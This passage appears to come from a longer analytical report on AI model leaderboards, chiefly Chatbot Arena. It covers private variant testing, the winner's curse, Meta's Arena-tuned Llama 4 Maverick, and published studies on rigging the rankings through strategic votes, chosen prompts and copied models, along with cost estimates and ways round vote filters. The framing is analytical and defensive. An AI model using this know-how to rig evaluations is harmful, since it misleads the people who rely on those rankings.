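Chess federations limit this by keeping a single record for each player under their real name, so a bad tournament stays on it. Online accounts cost little or nothing, so publishers have to find and ban the extra ones. Valve, which publishes the team game Dota 2, banned more than 40,000 accounts in February 2020 for abusing its matchmaking. PC Gamer's *Valve bans more than 40,000 Dota 2 accounts for 'abusing matchmaking'* (2020) adds that Valve made its smurf detection more sensitive, while warning that this could occasionally affect ordinary players.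 When it banned the 90,000 smurfs, Valve also traced them to their owners' main accounts and threatened to punish those too. GosuGamers reports that Valve permanently blocks a banned account's phone number from ranked play, so each fresh start requires a new number.

These rules also affect players with an understandable reason for a second account. Valve banned almost all professional players' smurf accounts, according to Dot Esports' *Dota 2 pros unable to play ranked after losing smurf privileges*. Usually only 10 to 15 players at that level are looking for a match at once, so a professional using their main account can wait more than 40 minutes.

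Arena does not limit each developer to one entry, and such a limit would make little sense because a company's models usually differ from one another, unlike several accounts held by the same player. But a company that privately tests many variants and releases the one with the best score gets the same advantage as a player with five accounts.

### Private testing before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed study of this practice. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private variants, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, using prompts that asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company.

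"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta on Arena, all in March, just before the company released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's board for questions about images, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong when asked who made it. The three-month study also covered Meta's preparation for a major launch, which may have raised its count.

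In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. The researchers also argue that a company could hardly take the lead twice in about a week without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but the dates don't show how many variants Google tested.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. When they asked Arena about this, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

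The paper calls this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. The written rules had apparently not made that clear, and a small lab could easily have missed the opportunity.

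### How much luck adds to the best score

Cohere tested the advantage on Arena. In March 2025 it entered Aya-Vision-8B twice under different code names, without telling Arena that the two models were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which gives a margin of about 30 on the difference, so the 17-point gap could easily have arisen by chance. Arena made this point in its reply, but Singh and colleagues' argument does not depend on the gap being statistically significant. A developer who enters two identical models and keeps the higher score benefits from chance differences between the scores.

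The average benefit is easy to calculate. If N variants are equally good, and each score has a standard error s, the highest score is too high by

s × m(N)

on average, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. By the earlier estimate of 347/√n, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants would therefore look about 14 points too good.

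| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 30,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points too high | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 5 |

Arena's analysis gives a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Ties may explain the difference from the 14-point estimate, because counting a tie as half a win makes results less variable. If a third of votes are ties, the standard error falls by almost a fifth and the estimate falls from 14 points to about 12.

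A gain of 11 to 14 points is enough to move a model up several places near the top of the leaderboard, but it is far less than the 100 points that Singh and colleagues give in one place for testing ten variants. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that testing 20 variants gains about 50 points. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure, but only about 27 to produce the second. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily, so the simulation could not show how large the effect is on the real site. That objection is right, but choosing the highest of several uncertain scores still inflates the result.

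### What fresh votes remove

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. Arena responds that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These new votes were not used to choose the variant, so they are not biased in its favour.

If Arena pools the old and new votes, the inflation shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. The best of 50 identical variants starts 14 points too high after 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes cut that to 7 points, and 27,000 new votes cut it to about 1.4. The inflation fades, as Arena says, but a launch gets most of its publicity in the first days, when the score is most inflated. Arena could remove the effect immediately by calculating the public score only from votes cast after the release, though the confidence interval would be wider at first. It has already rescored Claude Fable 5 in a similar way on some of its leaderboards.

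Another approach is to estimate the inflation and subtract it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks. The method splits the tasks at random, picks the winner on one part and measures how far its score falls on the rest. Repeating this many times and adjusting for the full number of tasks gives an estimate of how much of the winner's score is luck. On 100 artificial benchmarks with known correct scores, the method cut the winner's average excess by about 85%, from about 1.4 percentage points to 0.21.

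The same idea could work with votes, but only Arena could apply it properly. The calculation requires the votes on the losing variants, and Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private battles from the data it releases.

### Real differences between variants

In practice, a developer has little reason to submit 27 identical models. The variants usually differ in their final stages of training, and voters really do prefer some of them to others. The part of the gain that comes from these differences remains when the published variant is rated on fresh votes.

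Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The top variant will score about 24 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck and will disappear after enough new votes, leaving a real lead of about 17 points.

Cohere's other experiment may be an example. The company entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in its internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly more than the margin of error on the difference, so it is probably at least partly real. One pair is not enough to show how much variants usually differ.

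Arena regards this kind of gain as a benefit. It argues in its reply that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and that any large boost has to come from real improvement. This is a fair point if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's eventual users. A developer choosing between variants normally has to compromise, because one may write better prose and another better code. A private Arena score pushes that choice toward whatever Arena's voters reward, including length, formatting and a confident tone. The chosen variant is better at winning votes on Arena, but it may not be better for a hospital or a software company.

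Unequal testing can also change which company ranks higher. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a slightly weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could test several variants, while the other developer submitted only one. Even if both developers can test equally, a shared leaderboard may lead them to make similar models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that a common benchmark can lead competitors to invest in the same capabilities.

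Companies also have ordinary reasons to enter several models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that a model with no chance of leading the overall table might still rank first among models with public weights or among small, cheap ones. OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 were clearly weaker than its flagship but competed in a different category. A cap on entries would have to allow for this, even though extra entries can also shift other models' ranks.

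### Who gets the votes and the data

Private testing also gives developers data on what Arena's users ask. When a model appears in a battle, its developer can usually see the prompt, because Arena sends it to the developer's own servers. A developer with more models in more battles therefore sees more prompts.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with public weights but undisclosed training data or code together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that the study had undercounted open models, whose real share was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly over definitions, since the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

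Several things contribute to the imbalance:

- **Variants.** When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
- **Selection rates.** On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.
- **Hosting.** A developer who runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it. One whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data on that model.
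- **Retirement.** A model that no longer appears in battles brings in no new data.

The selection rates probably exaggerate the difference. Each is the highest daily figure for any of a company's models, from a sample of only about 5,800 battles over three months. Picking the highest of many noisy figures inflates the rate, just as picking the best of many variants inflates a score. Companies with more models also had more chances to record a high figure. Still, LMArena confirms that it deliberately showed new and top-rated models more often.

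Extra battles don't in themselves raise a model's score. The advantage comes from what a developer can learn from the prompts and votes.

### Models retired without notice

Of the 243 public models in the study, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, but Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues call the others "silently deprecated", meaning dropped without notice, though their counts seem to include some officially retired models. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones had been retired or become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary models, a fairly small difference.

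Arena's rules at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three companies offered a better model at the same price or less. The "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough. It was also unclear which price applied to the many open models that Arena hosted for free.

Retiring models can weaken the links between models that a rating pool depends on. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between seven models of known strength. The Bradley-Terry fit ranked them correctly when all the models could meet, but got the order of the four weakest wrong when each could meet only a few of the others. If two groups of models never meet, no calculation can put them on one scale. The researchers did not show that Arena had reached that point, and Arena reduces the risk by keeping the votes on retired models.

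### Training on Arena data

To see how much training on Arena data might help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether they had improved more broadly.

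| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. In rating terms, the model went from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it, although its general knowledge did not improve.

Arena objected that this experiment used no human votes and so did not measure gains on the real leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that figure comes from comparing many different models, and it doesn't guarantee that training which raises a model's score from an AI judge will raise its score from human voters by the same amount. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena's kind of prompts, but it only weakly supports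 any estimate of how many leaderboard points that training adds.

Developers can learn which topics are common on LMArena and what kinds of answers win, and those lessons apply to new prompts too. LMArena argues that developers can't prepare for its test because about 70% of each month's prompts are new, but that only prevents them from memorising most of the questions.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for Arena came to light a few weeks before the paper. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, one of the new models. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in the announcement's text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

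Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models scored higher, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

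Luck in choosing the best of 27 variants would add about 13 points after 3,000 votes each, far too little to explain the fall. More votes on the experimental model would not have revealed the problem, because voters did prefer its answers. The score was misleading because it belonged to a model that the public couldn't use.

Meta said that it had optimised the experimental version for "conversationality" and that it often tries several variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

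In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the Financial Times a less favourable account. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds that, according to LeCun, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun's account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can pick a different variant for each test without training any of them on the answers. Readers will still credit all the results to one model.

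### Which rules Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy as it stood in late October 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants permanently | Developers receive the results privately, and only models open to the public are ranked |
| Set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed if Arena has capacity, with no stated limit |
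| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No quotas |
| Favour pairs whose results would reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list of models retired from battles |

Arena fully adopted only the last of these recommendations. Its choice of how to pair models is defensible, because the recommended method saved few votes in LMSYS's own tests. The lack of a limit on variants is harder to defend, because a limit would reduce both how much a large developer benefits from luck and how much extra data it gets.

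Arena added the "preliminary" label for models tested before release, but its first proposal was weaker. That proposal would have labeled a score only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and would have removed the label after 2,000 fresh votes. A developer with ten variants would have avoided the label, even though the best of ten identical variants scores about 12 points too high after 2,000 votes each. The label now applies however many variants the developer tested, but Arena has not said how many fresh votes are "enough" to remove it.

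Other changes address the Maverick problem. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's general release must release the model within two weeks, in addition to giving the written confirmation that the public version will be identical. Every listed model must stay available for at least 30 days. In April 2026 the policy still let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, which could make the model behave differently on Arena than elsewhere. The October version no longer mentions this option.

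A developer can still withdraw an unreleased variant partway through testing. Once Arena starts testing a public model, neither Arena nor the developer can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Letting developers withdraw unfinished experiments is sensible, but it means the public sees only the variants that did well enough to be released.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer tested and their scores. Arena publishes the full history of its public scores, but its policy doesn't promise either of these. Even without the variants' scores, a reader who knew that a model was the best of 27, with 3,000 votes each, could allow for about 13 points of luck. The scores would show whether the whole family was strong or one variant stood out.

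### Income from the companies it ranks

These decisions are more sensitive because the customers for Arena's paid evaluations include the developers it ranks. By June 2026, those evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. A strict limit on private variants, or a rule that made their failures public, could make Arena less attractive to these customers. In a March 2026 podcast, TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest.

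When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. It also promised to keep the leaderboard free, reserve a sizable share of battles for public and open-source models, and offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions. Outsiders can rerun the public ranking program on the released votes, but they can't check how LMArena allocates private tests.

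None of the evidence suggests that Arena changes scores for paying customers. A customer could still gain an advantage, because Arena sells detailed feedback from the same community that votes on the leaderboard. A developer who buys more of this feedback can tune its next model more closely to Arena's voters, which can earn the model a higher score under the same rules as everyone else's. Constantin reports that Arena's chief executive sees companies such as Surge and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models, as competitors for the same budgets.

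Valve also makes money from the people it rates, but it has millions of players and can afford to ban 90,000 accounts. Arena has far fewer customers, and losing one large AI company would hurt it much more. Arena has also faced less pressure from rivals since March 2026, when Yupp, a startup that also used crowds to compare models, closed. Arena could ease the concern by publishing how many private tests each developer ran and whether that developer was a paying customer. Outsiders could then check whether customers get more tests and whether their models do better on Arena than in evaluations that Arena doesn't sell.

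## Deliberate manipulation of rankings

In 1996 Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia, became one of the highest-rated chess players in the United States. His rating had risen from 1873 in the late 1970s to 2712. US chess records show that he played 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments over about five years, Grinberg reports in *Killer Bloodgood*.

Bloodgood organised the prison's chess and had once calculated ratings for Virginia's chess federation. Critics accused him of telling inmates to lose to newcomers, which gave the newcomers high initial ratings, and then beating them to take their points. Bloodgood denied this, saying that he had beaten the only opponents he could play and had warned the US Chess Federation that a closed pool of players could inflate ratings.

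His explanation is possible, because a newcomer's first rating depends on the ratings of the people they play. If those ratings are too high, each newcomer brings too many points into the pool, and the strongest player gradually collects them. According to *claude frizzel bloodgood*, a page on Chessgames.com, he won over 91% of his games. That corresponds to a lead of about 400 points, so at his peak his opponents should have averaged about 2300, which is master level. Virginia players who had faced him told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700. If they were right, his opponents really played at about 1300, and the whole pool's ratings were about 1,000 points too high, an error that only games against outsiders could reveal.

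The federation investigated when his rating qualified him for the US Championship, and did not invite him. Some accounts say it also changed its rating rules to stop closed pools. But its Ratings Committee gave other reasons for the overhaul it proposed in 1997, mainly the arrival of fast-improving juniors. The overhaul would still have helped against closed pools, because its new bonus points for unusually strong results did not apply to anyone who met the same opponent twice in an event.

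Online players arrange results by win-trading. Two players search for a match at the same quiet hour, so that the game pairs them, and one loses on purpose. If both start at 1500 and the K-factor is 20, ten such wins in a row would raise the winner to about 1578. Win-traders leave traces, because the same accounts keep meeting and their games end quickly.

Anyone can vote on Arena, so a person who wants to fix a match can decide the result themselves, even though the AI models can't choose their opponents or arrange to lose.

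### Why votes on other models count

An attacker can promote a model by voting for it whenever it appears, but on a site with hundreds of models, any one model rarely appears. The attacker can also promote it by voting in battles between other models, because a Bradley-Terry fit calculates all the scores together.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each meet the others in 100 votes:

| Pair | Honest votes | After five votes change |
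|---|---|---|
| A against B | 48–52 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 55–45 |
| Total wins for A | 108 | 108 |
| Total wins for B | 112 | 107 |

B starts about 9 rating points ahead of A. If five people who prefer B to C vote for C instead, A moves about 2 points ahead of B, even though no votes involving A have changed and B still beats A head to head.

When all pairs meet equally often, the fit ranks models by average win rate. This gives the same order as the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. In the example, B's 112 wins equal the points it would receive if 100 voters had ranked all three models.

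Voting theorists have long known two ways to exploit the Borda count. Supporters of A can place B below C even though they think B is better, as in the example. They can also nominate extra candidates. Suppose B beats A in 55% of votes, A beats C in 65% and B beats C in 60%. With 100 votes per pair, B leads by 115 wins to 110. Entering two more copies of C gives A another 130 wins and B another 120, which puts A ahead by 240 to 235.

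### Strategic votes, prompts and copies

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested these weaknesses on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They also tested a method specific to AI leaderboards, in which the attacker votes honestly but asks only questions that suit the favoured model. For each model, they looked for the largest rise they could produce within a fixed budget.

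| Method | Budget | Largest rise | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, calculating the best choice each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
| Votes, following a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 models rose more than 10 places |
| Prompts in a favourable language | 10,000 votes | 15 places | Some ranks changed after 500 votes |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | Most rises were 1 to 7 places |
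| Copies and prompts together | Both budgets | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

The simple rule is to vote for the favoured model when it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. It needs far less computing than the first method and moved 15 models into the top five, compared with the first method's eight. Strategic voting requires knowing which models wrote the answers, and several research groups have shown that an attacker can often work this out despite the hidden names.

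The budget of 10,000 votes is about 10% of the dataset. Many models could make a smaller rise of two or three places with under 2% of the votes. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals were easiest to raise, because a few extra points put them above several others.

The results for prompts probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Fleisig and colleagues chose the language in which each model ranked highest and added copies of existing votes in that language. A language needed only 20 votes to qualify. A model can do well by luck in so few votes, and copying them thousands of times makes that luck look like strength. Copied votes on Croatian prompts raised one model from 38th to 23rd, and copied votes on Scots prompts raised another from 46th to 32nd. The researchers' regression supports this explanation, since rises tended to be larger when the chosen language had fewer votes.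 Real users asking new questions in Croatian might not produce the same results.

The test of copied models has a similar weakness. Each copy received the original's exact results, including any lucky ones, whereas a copy on the live site would collect fresh votes. The 45-place rise combines both methods, so it is an extreme case. It doesn't include strategic voting, although readers of the paper's abstract might think it does.

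### Earlier vote-rigging studies

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with Arena's developers, used about 1.7 million past Arena votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Moving the second-ranked model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. At the bottom of the table, 381 votes lifted a model four places. But the attacker needed about 65 battles for each useful vote, so moving from second to first meant starting about 45,000 battles.

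In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) reduced this waste by having a simulated attacker vote in every battle. With 20,000 added votes, about 1% of the total, the target models rose about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker used only battles involving the target. The targets started at about 92nd of 129 on average. The attacker always knew which models were answering in these tests, and when half the identities were unknown, the rise fell to between four and six places. Targets still rose five or six places when the attacker voted only in battles between other models.

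An attacker who could choose the pairs would need far fewer votes. Besides the removal and reversal tests described earlier, Oyarhoseini and colleagues tried adding votes, which is closer to what an outsider can do. Adding nine votes to their set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the leader. On the boards for image questions and website building, they found no way to change the leader even by adding 5% more votes. This result is hard to believe, because 25 and 12 reversals, respectively, were enough on those boards. Adding one vote between equal models has half the effect of a reversal, so a few dozen well-chosen additions should also have worked.

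Untargeted bad votes do less damage. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a model's rank moved by up to five places when 10% of votes were adversarial or careless. The paper also warns that leaderboards for image generators are open to manipulation.

### Copies of one's own model

A developer can also enter the same model several times and benefit from whichever copy ranks highest. Every copy appears on the leaderboard, whereas in private testing only the best variant becomes public.

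*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* proves that entering copies of a model can help its developer even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and all votes are honest. As with private variants, each copy is another chance of a lucky score. If ten developers each enter one model and the models are equally good, each developer has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

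Hays and colleagues tested this with simulated votes based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger on boards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert prompts, and for models whose scores were close to those of many others. Each extra copy helped further, but a little less than the one before.

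### How many votes an attack would need today

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Ten percent of Arena's 9.2 million text votes is about 920,000. The text board has averaged about 7,000 votes a day since 2023, so an attacker would have to match more than four months of normal voting, and Arena would very likely notice.

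But the site's total matters less than the number of votes on the models an attacker wants to move. If a model has n votes against roughly equal opponents and someone adds k votes against it, its score falls by about

347 × k / (n + k)

In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points and had only 4,255 votes. By this formula, about 90 extra defeats would have put Carbon behind Argon. At 65 battles per useful vote, the attacker would have needed to start roughly 6,000 battles, or fewer if Arena was showing the new model more often. Claude Opus 4.6 already had 84,109 votes, so lifting it from seventh to first would have taken about 6,200 extra wins and 400,000 battles.

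Attackers could therefore realistically mount a brief attack on a new leader, but not move an established model far. The effect also shrinks as votes accumulate, so if Carbon later had 28,000 votes, the same 90 defeats would lower its score by only about 1 point. These estimates assume that all the false votes get past Arena's filters, and they concern only the order of the scores, since Carbon's and Argon's intervals already overlapped.

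### Who would want to do it

Developers have a commercial motive to manipulate the rankings, but they would risk a scandal if Arena caught them. Gamblers have less to lose. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, has offered markets on which company will have the top model on Arena's text leaderboard at the end of a month. Gamblers can try to change the ranking by voting on Arena themselves, without having to bribe or threaten a player as they would to fix a tennis match.

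A brief attack can also be enough to win a bet, because the ranking only has to be wrong on the settlement date. A gambler who bet against the leader could profit by pushing it down, whichever model replaced it. Betting sites could reduce the temptation by settling bets on a model's average score over several weeks, or by declaring a draw when the leaders' confidence intervals overlap.

When the study with Arena's developers came out in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is limited reassurance, because a careful attacker's votes would look ordinary. None of the studies tested an attack on the live site, because that would have corrupted the real rankings.

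### Raising the cost of voting

The same study calculates the cost of an attack as

accounts × price per account + battles × price per battle + fixed cost of identifying models

Without any defences, an attack would need only one account and cost about $440 in total. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could use the site and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and another test to tell people from programs.

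Requiring an account tied to a phone number or social media profile makes each false identity harder to create. Most honest users already have a phone number or profile, but some may leave or ask different questions if they can't stay anonymous.

A limit on battles per account forces an attacker to use more accounts. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how much ordinary people use the site, for example by setting it at the median. A limit at the median would restrict about half of honest users, especially the regular visitors who cast a large share of votes.

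Arena could also ignore or give less weight to prompts it has seen before. The researchers estimate that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 more per prompt, or about $99,000 for the 45,000 battles needed to move a model from second to first. But Min and colleagues could still identify most models on new prompts, so the real cost may be much lower.

### Looking for suspicious votes

The researchers who worked with Arena's developers also tested a filter similar to LMSYS's, which flags people whose votes differ too much from the usual results. At their threshold, it wrongly flags about 1% of honest users. In battles that don't include the target model, it catches attackers who vote at random but not those who follow the public ranking.

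The researchers' defense was to publish slightly wrong scores, so that an attacker who relied on them would stand out. With larger errors, the defense caught more attackers but also put more models in the wrong order. Even small errors would scramble the order of the closely scored models at the top.

Min and colleagues tried simpler rules. Suspending anyone who gave the same answer 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who skipped every battle without the target model. With their stronger attack, mixing in about 20% ordinary votes cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

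They also tried discarding votes that went strongly against expectations. When they removed every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, attackers still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. This rule would also badly distort an honest leaderboard. If one model really wins 75% of votes against another, the site would discard the other 25%, and the stronger model would appear to win every time.

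Fleisig and colleagues suggest stopping people from looking through many battles without voting. This would make it harder to wait for a particular model to appear, but some honest users would vote at random to move on.

None of these checks catch people who ask questions in a language that favours a particular model and vote honestly. Giving each group of prompts equal weight would stop a large number of Croatian prompts from changing the overall ranking, but it would make small groups easier to exploit. If 40 languages counted equally, an attacker could control a fortieth of the ranking's total weight by dominating a language with only 20 votes.

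### Rankings that resist copies

The simplest defence against copies is a limit on how many similar models a developer can enter, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Hays and colleagues point out that a developer could make small changes to a copy to avoid detection. In their method, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its models in advance, and the site lowers a model's score if it exceeds the score of any model the developer ranked higher. This doesn't require the site to recognise copies.

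Cohere's two identical models, which scored 1052 and 1069 on Arena, are an example. The scores would have stayed the same if Cohere had ranked the second copy higher, but both copies would have received 1052 if it had ranked the first higher. Cohere could not have known which copy would score higher by chance, so on average its best score would have been no higher than with a single entry.

If developers rank their models correctly, the method also makes scores more accurate because it removes some errors caused by luck. But developers may have a reason to lie. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open one, and only the open one could win a category. If the company ranks the closed model higher and that model gets unlucky votes, the open model's score falls too. Applying the correction separately within each category solves this problem. Another version ignores the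 developer's ranking when the models' confidence intervals don't overlap, so enough votes can correct an honest mistake.

You-Rank-We-Rank would not stop someone from entering copies of a weak model to help a different model. The copies don't need high scores themselves, and they affect the other models' scores before the site makes its correction.

Fleisig and colleagues address this with a harmonic Borda count, in which first place is worth 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, so positions near the bottom matter little. The Pacific island of Nauru uses such a system in elections, while Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count. Political scientists have found that strategic voting and nomination work in Kiribati but seem much less effective in Nauru.

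The researchers adapted this idea by giving more weight to wins by strong models. With a mixture of three-quarters harmonic and one-quarter ordinary weights, the largest rise from ten copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average rise stayed almost the same, at 2.8 places compared with 2.7. The mixture also reversed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models when nobody was cheating. With fully harmonic weights, the average rise was 4.4 places, worse than with no defence.

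## How vote rankings compare with other measures of AI progress

Ratings are relative, so even a ranking based on many honest votes can fail to show how much the whole field has improved. Chess engines offer a way around this problem in chess, because they can evaluate the moves in any recorded game without using the players' ratings or the result.

### Judging chess moves with an engine

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a chess engine to test whether ratings had inflated. If they had, players rated 2600 in recent years would make worse moves than players rated 2600 in the 1970s. According to the paper's slides, the samples came from games played in 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09 in which both players were within 10 points of a round rating from 2200 to 2700, though the earliest period has no 2700 group.

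The engine calculated how much each possible move gave up compared with the best one. The researchers then fitted two numbers to each group of players, one for how well they notice small differences between moves and one for how reliably they avoid big mistakes. Together these give the chance p that a player in the group picks a particular move. If that move gives up δ pawns, then in any position

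expected error = sum of p × δ over all possible moves

The researchers averaged each group's expected error over the same set of positions, taken from the world championships of 2005 to 2007. Players rated 2700 in 2006–09 had an expected error of about 0.057 pawns per move, and those rated 2200 about 0.088. A difference of 100 rating points therefore corresponds to only about 0.006 pawns per move, so detecting rating inflation takes many moves.

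Regan and Haworth found little or no difference between the periods they compared at any rating level. In *Understanding distributions of chess performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth add that the number of strong players grew as predicted by a simple model that assumes no rating inflation. Regan later wrote, as KWRegan in the forum thread *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, that data up to 2013 also count against the common claim that ratings have inflated by 100 to 150 points since about 1980. The increase in players rated above 2700 was therefore probably real progress, at least until 2013.

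Chess engines used to evaluate players can also change how those players play. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that players with the same ratings began to get different results around 2020, while the ratings barely changed. It suggests that a stronger free engine, Stockfish 12, had improved players' preparation. The study can't confirm this because it did not examine moves, but it cites research on Go that found professionals made better moves after neural-network engines appeared.

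### Tests with checkable answers

No program can grade every Arena answer as an engine grades a chess move, because many prompts have no best answer. Researchers instead test models on tasks with checkable results, such as a physics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. A model's score on these tasks doesn't depend on which other models are tested, so every model's score can rise at once.

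The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. One evaluation has 70 scientific research tasks and gives a model credit for a task only if its work passes every check. Another has 1,000 difficult exam questions. About 60% of the index uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. But some of the index has no answer key. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, tests long office projects partly by comparing two models' work, and reports the result as an Elo score.

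Tests also stop being useful when models get too good at them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known set of science questions from its index for this reason in September, then changed the index again in October. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 57 on an earlier version can't be compared with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5's 58 on the current one, just as Arena scores from different years can't be compared. Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale.

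METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in skilled-human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

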